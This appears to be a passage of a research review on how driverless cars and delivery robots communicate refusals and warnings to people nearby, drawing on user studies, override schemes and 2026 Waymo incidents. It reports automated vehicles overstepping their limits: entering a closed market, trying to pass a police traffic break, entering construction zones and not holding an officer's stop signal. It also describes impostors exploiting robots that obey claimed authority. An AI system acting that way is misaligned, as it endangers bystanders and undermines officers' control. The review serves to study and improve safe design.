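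Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *eHMI for All*, point out that most studies involve one pedestrian and one automated vehicle. Such studies can show the advantages of an instruction but not its main danger, which arises when other people are present. An instruction saves people from having to work out what the car's state means for them. One of Xu and colleagues' participants complained that a light alone showed what the car was doing but not "what it wants me to do". However, Tran and colleagues cite research in which people liked advice no better than information about the vehicle.

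People may also read a description as an instruction. Xu and colleagues displayed a standing figure while the car slowed and a walking figure once it had stopped, intending both to describe the car. Seven of 32 participants took the walking figure as advice to cross. One deaf participant, who made out the spoken word "stopped", said it "helped me go". This was harmless in the experiment, where the car always stopped to let people cross. If a car has stopped because another car is about to run a red light, "STOPPED" could lead a pedestrian to step into the road, even though it is true and allocentric. "NOT MOVING" might do the same.

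The objection to instructing pedestrians is weaker for "don't walk", because a mistaken "don't walk" usually delays someone by a few seconds, while a mistaken "walk" could get them killed. Audi once proposed a laser that would spell out "Stop!" to pedestrians. Such an instruction could still endanger someone halfway across the road, who might obey by standing still in the traffic lane.

### One light for pedestrians, drivers and cyclists

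Drivers and cyclists near a stationary car see the same signals as pedestrians. Colley and colleagues tested whether one light would work for all three groups. Forty people took each role in turn in virtual reality, sometimes with other people standing nearby or crossing their path. The automated car had either no signal or a cyan band on all four sides that blinked when the car gave way.

Participants crossed a two-lane road as pedestrians. As cyclists, they rode straight on while automated cars beside them waited to turn right across their path. As drivers, they wanted to turn left at a junction without signs or lights. Under German rules, each of the three cars there had to wait for another, so none could go until one gave up its priority.

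With the light, average perceived safety across the three roles rose from 0.64 to 1.62 on a scale from −3 to 3, and trust rose from 2.97 to 3.72 out of 5. The effects on behaviour were less consistent. Drivers entered the junction about 1.3 seconds sooner, cyclists entered theirs 1.4 seconds later, and pedestrians' timing did not change significantly. In two of the three traffic conditions, cyclists looked at the automated cars more when the light was in use, so interpreting it may have slowed them down.

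Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can serve all three groups. They write that they did not explain the light, to see whether people would understand it intuitively. But they told participants in the introductory text, which is in the appendix, that the strip would blink as soon as the vehicle intended to let them cross. The experiment is therefore evidence that people in different roles feel safer with a light whose meaning they know. It does not show that bystanders would understand the light unaided, and one participant remarked that the blinking might need an explanation.

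Some participants said the signal came too late because it didn't start blinking until the car had fully stopped. The researchers recommend starting it when the car is three to five seconds away. An early signal would suit a car that gives way, but a car might not decide to refuse until after it has stopped.

The automated car gave way every time, and Colley and colleagues say that researchers still need to test messages for cars that don't. When a car refuses to move, it would be harder to use one message for all three groups, because they need to know different things. Other drivers at the junction would learn from "I am not moving" that they could go, while a pedestrian might need to know that stepping out was dangerous. A band on all four sides would show everyone the same pattern.

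### Signals for deaf and hard-of-hearing people

Pedestrians with hearing loss can't rely on the sound of traffic they are not looking at. Only 11 of the 620 publications focus on differences in mobility, senses or cognition. Xu and colleagues began with two focus groups, with 12 people in total, who were deaf or hard of hearing or worked on accessibility or vehicle interfaces. Participants ranked a light bar, text and symbols highest among six designs. A smiling car came fifth, and a light that pointed at the pedestrian it had detected came last. Participants also wanted more than one kind of signal at once and no advice about crossing; one said, "The choice has to be down to the pedestrian."

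Sixteen hearing people and 16 deaf or hard-of-hearing people crossed a street in virtual reality in front of an automated car that stopped for them. The car showed either no active visual signal, a light strip alone, the strip with the words "SLOWING" and then "STOPPED", or the strip with the standing and walking figures. In half the trials, it also played spoken messages. The table gives averages for all 32 people, with time measured from when the car began to slow.

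| Visual signal | Perceived safety (−3 to 3) | Time before stepping out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 7.10 s |
| Light | 1.30 | 6.36 s |
| Light and text | 2.12 | 6.03 s |
| Light and figures | 2.01 | 6.09 s |

Text and figures made people feel safer than the light alone did, and eight participants said they did not understand what the light meant. The light was still useful because people could see it from further away. Gaze recordings showed that they tended to look at the light first, then at the text or figure as the car came closer. Nineteen people ranked the figures first and 12 ranked the text first, but the researchers recommend combining the light with text because some people mistook the walking figure for permission to cross.

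Speech raised perceived safety from 1.17 to 1.68 but did not make people cross sooner. Only nine of the 16 deaf or hard-of-hearing participants said they could hear it. None of the four who used British Sign Language could make out the words by ear, although two heard a sound and could match it to the text on the display. One participant could hear "stopped" but not the longer message before it, which used the word "deaccelerating". Another missed the speech while crossing but heard it when the researchers replayed it afterwards through a headset. Xu and colleagues suspect that this person missed it because they were concentrating on the road, which could also happen to hearing pedestrians.

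Text does not suit everyone either, because English is not the first language of some people who use sign language. Repeating a message through more than one channel therefore helps with cars, as it does with delivery robots.

The deaf and hard-of-hearing group looked at the car for 4.95 seconds on average, compared with 3.32 seconds in the hearing group. The researchers suspect the deaf and hard-of-hearing group was more cautious, but its members were 20 years older on average, so age may explain part of the difference. If people who cannot hear traffic do watch a car for longer, a car that refuses to move and holds their attention could keep them from noticing the danger it has stopped for.

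### Signals on public roads

Few of these designs have been deployed. Tran and colleagues found 29 concepts for passenger cars, including some that display smiles or project crossings, but only ten deployments. In China, Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai rely mainly on the motion of their cars. Navya, which makes driverless shuttles, and the start-up Drive.ai experimented with text, symbols and emoji.

Waymo has developed external signals further than most companies. In 2020, it put a display on the roof of its taxis to help riders find the right car. TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions* describes two later messages. Moving grey and white rectangles mean the taxi is going to yield to pedestrians, and a yellow figure means somebody is crossing the road. Electrek (2023) reports that other roof icons show when a rider is getting in or out. Waymo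 says cyclists also get a visual cue when a door might soon open.

When Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot system is driving, turquoise lamps glow steadily in the car's front and rear lights and wing mirrors. They let police see whether the person behind the wheel is allowed to do something other than drive. Mercedes-Benz says turquoise did better than other colours in studies with test subjects. The lamps look the same whether the car is moving or standing still, so they don't show what it will do next or why it has stopped.

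Even this signal needed special permission. In December 2023, Mercedes-Benz (2023) announced one permit to test the lamps on California freeways and another to fit them to production cars in Nevada from model year 2026. A German exemption followed in 2025, but it covers only testing and is valid until July 2028, according to EMobility+'s *Mercedes-Benz Becomes First Automaker Approved for Special Marker Lights for Automated Driving* (2025).

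Lighting rules limit the signals companies can use. American and Canadian standards restrict the colours and flashing patterns of a vehicle's lamps, and a United Nations regulation allows only white symbols in projections onto the road. Where that regulation applies, a car could not project a red bar to keep people back. Colours also have established meanings. Some of Colley and colleagues' participants wanted amber or red instead of cyan because they would be easier to notice, but drivers already associate amber with turning and red with stopping.

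Most rules specific to automated vehicles concern lamps that show whether a car is driving itself. Singapore requires distinctive lighting for this purpose. China drafted a standard for such lamps in 2023, and the engineering body SAE has published a recommended practice. These lamps would not explain the delay to a driver stuck behind an empty taxi, who can already see that nobody is driving it.

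Two of Waymo's signals give a reason for stopping. The yellow figure shows a driver behind that somebody is crossing, and the door icons show that a rider is getting in or out. Both kinds of stop are usually over in seconds, so the driver can infer that the wait will probably be short. Neither kind would normally have kept Offenkrantz waiting through ten green lights. None of the deployed signals that Tran and colleagues describe shows that a car has stopped because it has a fault, because it is waiting for remote staff or because another vehicle is about to run a light.

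## Telling people about a danger the machine has detected

An automated taxi that has stopped because another car is about to run a red light could warn people about that car. The warning would be a perception message, which conveys what the machine has detected, rather than an intent message, which conveys what it will do next. People can easily mistake one for the other, or take either as a promise that they can cross.

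| Message | What it covers | What a pedestrian may wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| "I see you" | The machine has detected the pedestrian | It will stop for me |
| "I see a danger" | The machine has detected something that could hurt people nearby | It would warn me of any other danger too |
| "I am stopping because of it" | What the machine is doing, and why | Other vehicles have noticed the danger and will stop as well |
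| "It is safe for you" | Nothing will hit the pedestrian on the way across | The machine can vouch for the whole street until I reach the other side |

When a machine refuses to move because it has detected a danger, the message "I am stopping because of it" is usually reliable, since it describes only the machine's own detections and plans. The machine cannot guarantee that "It is safe for you" is true, because it cannot reliably predict what every nearby driver will do over the next few seconds.

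### "I see you" is not "I will stop"

In *Communicating Awareness and Intent in Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, Mahadevan, Somanath and Sharlin use "awareness" to mean that the vehicle acknowledges the pedestrian's presence, and "intent" to mean its next action, such as stopping or not stopping. In 2018, they asked ten people with interface design experience to sketch signals for a driverless vehicle at a crossing. All 34 designs conveyed intent, and 22 also conveyed awareness.

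The researchers then built four prototypes and tested them on a Segway in a corridor and on a car in a car park, with ten people in each study. The awareness signals included blue lights, a voice that said "I see you", and a display with eyes that followed the pedestrian. The intent signals included coloured lights, a vibrating phone and a printed hand that waved people across. All participants thought both kinds of information were important, but six in the Segway study and seven in the car study considered intent more important. One explained that people expect a driver who has seen them to slow down, "but you never know".

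Participants had a sheet describing each prototype, so the studies show what people want from signals they understand. A stranger who sees eyes following them may be more confident that the car will stop. On a taxi that refuses to move, "I see you" could also look like an invitation to cross, even if the taxi has stopped for another reason, so it would be better to leave the message out.

### A warning from a parked car

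*Increasing Pedestrian Safety Using External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles for Signalling Hazards* (Colley, Li and Rukzio, 2021) tests a message that only reports a danger. It proposes that automated vehicles parked at the kerb keep watching the road and warn pedestrians of approaching traffic, which parked cars often hide.

Twenty people crossed a street in virtual reality, stepping out between parked vehicles. When the system detected traffic five seconds away, or about 70 metres at 50 km/h, a warning flashed twice a second on the side of a parked vehicle or on the pavement, with or without an arrow showing where the traffic was coming from. In half the trials, participants also had to compare letters on a screen across the street, which distracted them. Each person crossed twice without a warning, once while distracted.

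People took an average of 22.8 seconds to cross without a warning, 23.7 seconds with a warning that included an arrow and 25.9 seconds with one without an arrow. The types of warning did not differ significantly from each other or from no warning. People trusted the display on the vehicle slightly more than the one on the pavement (3.20 against 2.98). Crossing time is a poor measure of how well a warning works, because a good warning should make people wait when traffic is coming.

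Approaching vehicles hit six participants. Three were hit in trials without a warning, which made up only a fifth of all trials. Colley and colleagues conclude that the warnings made crossing safer, but even if the warnings had no effect, three or more of the six collisions would fall in those trials about one time in ten.

Most participants still based their decision on the speed and distance of the approaching vehicles, as the researchers had hoped, but some took the warnings as instructions, and some expected them to be completely reliable. Seven would have preferred the display on the far side of the road, where they could see it as they reached the traffic. A warning on a delivery robot at the kerb would have the same drawback, because people could no longer see it once they had walked past the robot.

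Participants tended to prefer the arrow, but the researchers advise against it so that people have to look for traffic themselves. People waited between the parked vehicles for 5.6 seconds when the warning had no arrow and 4.2 seconds when it had one, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. But they waited almost as long, 5.4 seconds, when there was no warning. Vehicles also came from only one side for most of each trial, so the experiment could hardly test whether an arrow makes people neglect the other side. The case against showing the direction is therefore weak, especially when a van hides the car, but a robot that indicates one car should not imply that there are no others.

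### What linked signals show about other vehicles

A car would have better grounds for telling a pedestrian "it is safe for you" if it had information about the vehicles around it. In *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*, Tran, Parker and colleagues (2024) tested signals that combine such information. Thirty-two people crossed a two-way street in virtual reality. An automated car in the near lane always stopped for them. In the far lane, an automated car stopped, a human-driven car stopped, or no vehicle stopped.

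With unlinked signals, the car in the near lane projected a green zebra crossing onto the road even when the far lane was unsafe. With linked signals, which also took account of human-driven cars, it projected a red crossing while the far lane was unsafe and a green one when both lanes were safe. The red crossing therefore meant roughly that the car had stopped for the pedestrian but there was a danger in the other lane. A car that refuses to act needs to convey something similar, although this car was yielding to the pedestrian.

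| | No signals | Unlinked | Linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time before stepping out | 12.8 s | 10.5 s | 12.2 s |
| Collisions in 96 trials | 7 | 10 | 12 |

People felt safer with either kind of signal than with none, but not significantly safer with linked signals than with unlinked ones. The evidence that linked signals made people more cautious comes from interviews, in which 18 of the 32 said the red crossing made them hesitate or pay attention. The timings support this only weakly. People stepped out significantly sooner with unlinked signals than with none, but their timings with linked signals did not differ significantly from those in either other condition.

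The differences in collisions were not significant either, and nothing in the counts suggests that linking the signals prevented any. All 29 collisions happened in the far lane. People attributed 13 to misjudging distance or time, partly because of the simulation, and 10 to expecting the vehicles to stop or slow down. Three people had misread the unlinked green crossing as covering the whole street.

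Nobody blamed a collision on misreading the linked signals, but 17 people found the red crossing confusing or hesitated because of it. A zebra crossing normally means that people may walk, but red means they should not. One participant wouldn't consider crossing when it was red, and another crossed as usual because it looked like a zebra crossing. The researchers had intended it to mean that people could cross but should take care. They had explained the linked signals to half the participants beforehand, but eight of the 17 came from that half.

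The linked cars also displayed a Wi-Fi symbol to show that they were connected. The symbol confused 11 of the 16 people who had received no explanation, and five of the 16 thought its spreading waves were a signal to cross. Some people who knew that the cars were connected expected every automated car to stop once one had stopped for them. A car that refuses to move and displays "stopping for danger" could likewise lead people to wrongly expect the traffic beside it to stop.

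Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful*, studied unlinked signals on a road where cars yielded in one lane but not the other. The 45 participants were most often misled when cars in the far lane signalled that they were yielding but cars in the near lane kept coming. Instructions such as "Walk" misled people more often than allocentric messages such as "Braking". The researchers counted people as misled if they spent unusually little time both looking at the dangerous lane and waiting; they did not use collisions as the measure.

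Signals on the cars in one lane shortened the average wait from 11.7 seconds to between 7.6 and 9.5 seconds. When the cars in both lanes had signals, the wait rose to between 13.4 and 15.0 seconds, apparently because people had more to interpret. A warning about a danger may work less well on a street where all the other cars are also displaying signals.

### When the warning is wrong

In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot encounters pedestrians at a crossing 1,000 times, and in 20 of those encounters a car is about to run the light. The robot detects 90% of these dangers and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other encounters.

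| | Robot warns | Robot stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real danger | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No danger | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 warnings, or 27%, are correct. A harmless encounter rarely triggers a false alarm, but harmless encounters are so common that they produce most of the warnings. Detecting every danger would raise the share of correct warnings only to 29%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to about 65%. The share also depends on how common danger is at the location. At a junction with 200 real dangers in 1,000 encounters, 82% of the original detector's warnings would be correct. People who pass the safer crossing every day may learn to ignore the robot's warnings, even though people at the more dangerous junction take them seriously.

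The robot's silence is far more reliable than its warnings, since a danger is present in only two of the 933 encounters in which it stays silent. People may therefore be tempted to rely on it. Suppose that people looking for themselves miss one danger in 20, but always notice a danger after a warning. If they look only when the robot warns them, they will miss the two dangers that it misses, twice as many as they would miss without the robot. If they look every time and also heed its warnings, they will miss only about one danger in 10,000 encounters, provided that the robot's mistakes are unrelated to theirs. The detector can make the crossing more dangerous or much safer, depending on whether people keep looking.

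The robot and the pedestrian may well miss the same cars, since a parked van can block the view of both. The benefit in practice would therefore probably be smaller.

Some mistaken messages are also more dangerous than others. A false "I see a danger" usually makes someone wait a few seconds. If the robot displayed "safe to cross" whenever it detected nothing, it would be right 99.8% of the time, but its two mistakes could send people in front of a car. The robot should therefore not replace a cleared warning with a green light. People may still read the blank display as permission to go, although it could also mean that the robot has lost track of the car.

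### Overtrust and faulty signals

Overtrust means relying on a machine or its signal more than its reliability warrants. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, tested whether people would follow a signal that contradicted the car's motion. Sixty people crossed a road repeatedly in a walk-in simulator. The researchers had told them that a pulsing white light band meant a car was giving way, and many of the cars that gave way showed it.

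After 18 correct signals, the band came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept driving at 48 km/h. Of the 53 people in the analysis, 19 were on the road as the car passed. The researchers had excluded seven others because they often walked out in front of cars that were not yielding. Trust fell sharply after the faulty signal but largely recovered once the signals were correct again. When the fault recurred 13 trials later, five people were on the road.

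All five were in the group that normally saw the band come on a second after the car began to brake. Nobody in the group that normally saw it a second before braking was on the road, although the researchers had expected this early signal to encourage overtrust. They suggest that after the first fault, people in this group had learned to use the extra time to check whether the car was slowing down.

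The same danger can arise without any fault. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a car may signal that it is yielding to someone further down the road. A pedestrian closer to the car could think the signal is for them and step out. The message "I am stopping because of it" has the same weakness if the car is still moving and is set to stop past the place where the pedestrian wants to cross.

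Age may affect how people respond to faulty signals. Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust*, showed videos of a car in a car park to 19 people aged 23 to 38 and 17 people aged 65 to 77. A steady light in the windscreen meant that the car was driving itself, and a sweeping light meant that it would yield. The light matched the car's movements in all of the first 18 videos, but not in six of the next 18. In those six, the car either signalled that it would yield but drove straight on, or turned towards the pedestrian's path without the yielding signal.

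Average trust rose from 4.75 to 5.32 out of 7 after correct signals and fell to 4.04 after faulty ones. The older group trusted the signals more overall (5.17 against 4.29), and their usefulness ratings fell less after the faults. This may indicate overtrust, but Hensch and colleagues compared ratings rather than what people did. Older people may also have found the lights more useful for good reasons, such as poorer eyesight.

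Unlike most bystanders, the participants in both experiments had the signals explained to them and had time to learn how reliable they were. Surveys that report more trust cannot establish whether a signal is safe, because more trust helps only if the signal is reliable. For example, *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (Marcus, Pitts and Motamedi, 2025) found in an online survey of 153 people that external signals improved trust, perceived safety and understanding of a car's intent.

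### Showing how sure the machine is

A machine could discourage overtrust by showing how certain it is. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty on Display*, tested this with 26 people who crossed a street at night in virtual reality. An automated car displayed "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of either 90% or 20%, or showed its confidence through movement. To signal low confidence, it braked sharply, sped up again and then stopped. In every trial, it projected a green zebra crossing once it stopped.

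The researchers did not explain the signals to participants. In interviews, seven people said they understood the percentage as the car's confidence and six as the accuracy of its detection, but four took it for the battery level. Seven recognised the uneven braking as hesitation or uncertainty, while others thought the car had a system error, was confused or had changed its mind. Participants rated the percentage as more visible and more intuitive than the braking, and 19 of the 26 preferred it.

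People felt safer and trusted the car more when it displayed 90% than when it displayed 20%. One participant said they would cross at 90% and wait at 20%, but another would not feel secure even at 95%. Because the car always yielded, we can't tell from this experiment whether a low number would stop people from stepping in front of a car that was not going to yield. Luo and colleagues also cite an experiment in which showing a delivery robot's confidence made the robot seem more predictable but had little other effect.

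A percentage would be harder to interpret in a warning. The delivery robot's record of its refusal included a detection confidence of 94%, but that figure was for whether it had detected a car, not whether the car would run the light. Even with the right number, "CAR COMING 27%" might suggest that the road is probably clear, although a 27% chance of a speeding car is ample reason to wait.

Words may convey the uncertainty better. One untested suggestion is "CAR MAY NOT STOP", which tells people what to check without presenting a prediction as fact. If the car did brake, the warning would still have been true, so people who saw it brake would have less reason to dismiss the next one.

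## What people can do after a refusal

A stated reason is useful to bystanders if they can tell from it whether to wait, help, keep away or object. For example, a pedestrian who reads "CAR MAY NOT STOP" beside a stationary robot knows to wait and look, but one who hears "I'm busy" doesn't know whether to do anything. The table matches each kind of reason to a response. The example messages are invented.

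| Kind of reason | Possible message | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Danger nearby | "Car coming. I'm staying here." | Keep out of the road and look |
| Physical limit | "Kerb too high for my wheels." | Help, once the road is clear |
| Missing knowledge | "I can't tell if this puddle is safe." | Answer, or leave it to the operator |
| Priority | "Letting an ambulance out first." | Wait |
| Missing permission | "Waiting for my operator. About two minutes." | Wait, or contact the operator if it takes longer |
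| Law or other norm | "Vehicles aren't allowed past this sign." | Leave it alone, or object if the rule doesn't apply |

Objecting is the hardest of these responses to make. A shopkeeper may know that the sign is out of date, or that the "car" the robot detected is a reflection in her window, but telling the robot achieves nothing unless it can understand what she says or someone at the company answers.

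Even people who give the right help may not know whether it worked. In an older case in the AI Incident Database, traffic cones held up a Waymo taxi. Construction workers took the cones away, but the taxi stood still for a few more minutes, then drove off just as roadside staff arrived. Waymo's remote team had given it incorrect guidance. With a message that the taxi was still waiting for remote staff, the workers would have known that clearing the road was not enough.

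### Strangers at the peephole

For *Peek into the ‘White-Box’*, researchers in Sydney drove what looked like a delivery robot up to a puddle full of leaves on a university campus and stopped it there. Two lenses on the robot flipped open. Anyone who bent down and looked in saw a picture of the puddle, with the confusing part highlighted in colour, and a written request for help. People could answer aloud. The researchers listened, replied only with prepared phrases such as "Thank you", and drove the robot on once someone had helped.

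Over 15.5 hours, passers-by intervened 29 times, 12 alone and 17 in groups. In 27 of these interactions, they looked in and read the message first. According to the paper's results section, the people in the other two cleared the path without looking in, but according to its discussion, they looked in and left without helping.

Most people examined the puddle before they responded. In 23 cases they spoke to the robot, usually in a few words such as "Yeah, just keep going". Four people cleared the path and two pushed the robot forward. Those who read the message evidently understood that the robot needed a judgement about the puddle rather than a repair.

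"Keep going" was good advice because the puddle was safe. The same advice would be bad if the robot had stopped for a car hidden behind a van, and pushing the robot forward would be worse. The researchers warn that help from bystanders can be unreliable and needs oversight. A robot could reasonably accept a stranger's opinion of a puddle, but it should not enter a road just because a stranger says it is clear.

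Few people stopped. The researchers' estimates of foot traffic imply that about 13,200 people walked past, or roughly 450 for every intervention. There were about 930 passersby per intervention on the busiest path and about 200 at the two quieter sites. These numbers are rough because the estimates come from 15 minutes of video per site and some people probably passed more than once. Adding a beep made more people glance at the robot but didn't significantly increase how many helped.

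The researchers interviewed 21 people who had looked at the robot and walked on. Nine had not realised it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine could tell it was in difficulty but left it alone, five because they considered it somebody else's property, three because they felt unqualified, and one because they thought the waving flag was meant to summon university staff. A robot should therefore say whether it needs help from anyone passing or is waiting for its own staff.

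These interviews cannot explain why thousands of others walked past, since most of them never noticed the robot. The study also cannot show whether they would have helped if they had read the message, which was hidden behind the lenses. The people who did read it were already curious enough to bend down. The researchers contrast their low dropout rate with an earlier study in which a robot asked about 100 people for directions and only 36 finished giving them. But that robot approached people who might have had no interest in it. A peephole suits a request that can wait, but a warning about a car has to reach people who would never look in.

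### Which refusals a user may override

The robot can treat "keep going" as advice and ignore it, but it must obey an override. Slavkovik and colleagues list which refusals a user should be able to override. The last column of the table adds what this could mean for a bystander.

| Reason for refusing | May the user override it? | Consequence for a bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Not feasible | No | None, because the machine cannot act |
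| Unsafe for the user | Yes | May share the danger |
| Unsafe for the surroundings | No | Protected from dangers the machine has detected |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency | A damaged machine may endanger or obstruct them |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes | May suffer the harm without having a say |
| Inefficient | In an emergency | May lose help the machine was giving them |

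To override a refusal based on a norm, the user must show authority, accept liability, and also contest the machine's reason in a structured dialogue with it.

It is hard to separate danger to the user from danger to others. Slavkovik and colleagues' example of danger to the user is a medical robot that refuses a risky approach which a surgeon considers necessary, but the patient bears the risk, not the surgeon who gives the order. Their robot guide dog is also hard to classify. According to the table, its owner could order it to cross in front of the car that is running the red light, since the owner is the one in danger. Elsewhere in the paper, they argue that nobody should be able to override this refusal. Forbidding the override is better for bystanders, because the driver might swerve onto the pavement and another pedestrian might follow the robot into the road.

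The "yes" for illegal acts is also risky. In another of their examples, a passenger forces a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn because they need to reach a hospital. On an empty road, this breaks a rule but hurts nobody. But if the taxi has failed to detect a cyclist, its only objection is legal, so the passenger can override it and the taxi could hit the cyclist. Accepting liability determines who compensates the cyclist afterwards but doesn't prevent the collision.

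The table has no row for harm that a refusal itself causes. A paramedic stuck behind a stationary taxi is not its user, so the scheme gives them no way to make it move, even in a real emergency. City leaders in Austin said that Waymo cars had obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March 2026, according to a summary of a CNN investigation by Maxwell (2026), *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*. Nothing indicates that those cars were refusing to move, but a refusal in the same place would also have obstructed the response.

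One solution is to let any bystander stop a machine but let only verified people send it forward. Mistaken orders to stop, like mistaken warnings, usually cause only a delay. Emergency crews would still need a quick way to clear a vehicle from their path.

### False authority and deliberate obstruction

If a machine moves when certain people tell it to, others may impersonate them. According to Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), its cars recognise first responders and emergency vehicles by their appearance and features such as sirens and flashing lights. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what happens if the person who waves a car through a red light isn't a police officer. An impostor could easily buy a reflective jacket, but a car that demanded proof of identity from every officer directing traffic would block the junction.

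The car could obey anyone who signals it to stop, but have remote staff check the camera images before it follows a signal to go through a red light. Officers could also identify themselves electronically. The Police Executive Research Forum's *The Future of Autonomous Vehicles and Policing* (2025) repeats an earlier workshop's conclusion that police must be able to communicate securely with automated vehicles and their owners.

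People can invent an emergency as easily as they can fake a uniform. In two rows of the override table, a user can insist in an emergency, so a passenger in a hurry could claim to need a hospital. The risk of liability may deter a passenger whose name and card details the company holds, but not a stranger on the pavement. The stranger can also learn what to claim from the reason a robot gives. Saying "I only take orders from my operator" does no harm if the operator has to log in, but it helps impostors if the robot accepts anyone who says "I'm the operator".

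People can also learn how to obstruct a machine from the reasons it gives. The AI Incident Database records a case in San Francisco in which two men stood in the way of a Waymo taxi and demanded contact details from the woman inside. She felt trapped, and the company's support staff intervened. A sign reading "Waiting for person in front to move" would help an absent-minded pedestrian, but it would also show these men that blocking the taxi was working.

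Hiding the reason would have achieved little, since the men could see that the car wasn't moving. A 2024 version of Waymo's passenger guidance says a car may stay where it is until police arrive and may address bystanders through an external speaker. "Police are on their way" would be a better message in such a case, provided it was true.

Designers can limit misuse by stating the cause of a refusal but not the exact rule. Pedestrians need only a message such as "Person in the way". Adding "I stop for anything within two metres" would show people how to block the car. The exact distance belongs in the log, where engineers and investigators can read it. Warnings about danger should stay public even if a few people misuse them, because a pedestrian who isn't warned about a speeding car may be hit by it.

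### Three cars that people could not talk to

Events involving Waymo cars in autumn 2026 show how people cope when they have no clear way to tell a driverless vehicle what they want. In each case, a car moved when people wanted it to keep out or stay put, though none of these events was a reasoned refusal.

On 20 September, a Waymo car drove into the South Pearl Street Farmers Market in Denver 20 minutes before it opened. Staff had moved the barricades aside to let vendors' vehicles in, and the car followed them. Workers tried to stop it and clear a path for it. TechSpot's *A driverless Waymo car wandered into a farmers market* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt and that the market's manager did not consider the driving reckless. But the organisers did not know how to warn a driverless vehicle, and the city said it would ask Waymo what workers should do next time. According to Waymo, the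 car recognised the situation and found its own way out, but if it did recognise the situation, the workers had no way of knowing.

On 6 November, the California Highway Patrol (CHP) held back traffic on Interstate 280 while officers cleared debris, a manoeuvre known as a traffic break. A Waymo car edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars and paused. The officers communicated with the car only by blocking it with their own vehicles, one of which swerved into the gap, and the Waymo settled back into the stopped traffic. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the CHP had no contact with the company before or after the incident.

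California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing this incident and repeated entries into construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide.

Later that month, the company issued a recall because its cars could fail to stay stopped after an officer's hand signal at intersections where people direct traffic. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then temporarily hidden from it (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, the day of the traffic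 break.

An officer who sees a car stop cannot tell whether it will wait for a second signal before moving. A display reading "HOLDING FOR OFFICER" would show that it will, but the message would be dangerous if the software dropped the order as soon as a lorry came between the car and the officer. The car can safely acknowledge the order only if its software keeps the order in force until the officer withdraws it.

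These cases cannot show how often people fail to communicate with a driverless car. Waymo told CNN that such incidents make up a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, and successful exchanges rarely make the news.

### Whom to contact

Waymo's guide to its Jaguar taxis, updated in March 2025, gives police and firefighters a 24-hour hotline, and a code on the front side windows connects their phones to it. Callers state their name and agency and identify the car by its number, licence plate and location. Remote staff can confirm that the car will stay stopped, unlock its doors and lower its windows. To drive the car themselves, responders ask staff to authorise manual mode, through the hotline or by pressing a button on the steering wheel. They may have to prove who they are.

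First responders can also stop a Waymo car from driving itself by opening any door, and should keep one open until they have switched the car off or cut its low-voltage power. If the doors are locked and they need to get in at once, they may break a window. According to the guide, the car can still roll, so they should chock its wheels. If they cannot reach Waymo in an emergency, they may move the car by any appropriate means. Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person.

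In April 2026, the California DMV adopted stricter rules for autonomous vehicles. Companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can electronically order them to keep their vehicles out of an area, Autonomous Vehicle International reports. Each vehicle must also have a two-way voice link to a remote human operator by 1 July, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* reports that companies must annually update their plans for dealing with first responders.

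That deadline had passed four months before the traffic break, but the officers there used their cars instead of a phone. An answer within 30 seconds is fast enough when a taxi is blocking a fire station, but too slow when one is about to drive through a gap.

Members of the public have fewer options. San José Spotlight's *Is there a phone number residents can call* says residents can use Waymo's website, its general support line or a second number to ask the company to move a car. Waymo's guide describes the second number as dedicated to first responders, so calls about blocked driveways could compete with calls about fires. After the event, people can submit complaints and comments about Waymo's driving through the company's online form.

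California's 30-second limit applies only to calls from first responders. During the 50-minute delay at the traffic light, Offenkrantz called 911, and San Francisco officials told CNN that police often have to deal with stalled robotaxis. Companies could take some of these calls by printing a public phone number and the car's identification number on the back of the car, where a driver stuck behind it can read them without getting out.

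## Testing whether untrained people understand

A driver stuck behind a stopped taxi will call the number on its back only after realising that the taxi is not about to move. Designers are poor judges of whether their signals make this clear, because they already know what the signals mean. *Introducing the pictogram-based ocular motor and visual-perceptual symptom scale* shows how much expertise can matter. When 112 specialists matched ten pictograms of problems such as double vision to descriptions, every pictogram met both common pass marks for symbols, 67% and 85%. Among 62 non-specialists, only three met both and two met neither.

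### Five things to measure

To test whether people understand a refusal, researchers need to find out whether those people see the signal, recognise that the machine is staying still on purpose, can name the reason, can predict what the machine will do next, and respond safely. The table applies these questions to a delivery robot that won't cross the road because a car is coming.

| Measure | Question or observation | Good result | Worrying result |
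|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the signal | "What did you notice about the robot?" | Mentions its words, light or turn | Noticed nothing |
| Recognising a refusal | "What was it doing?" | "Staying there on purpose" | "Letting me go first" |
| Naming the reason | "Why?" | "A car was coming" | "It was stuck" |
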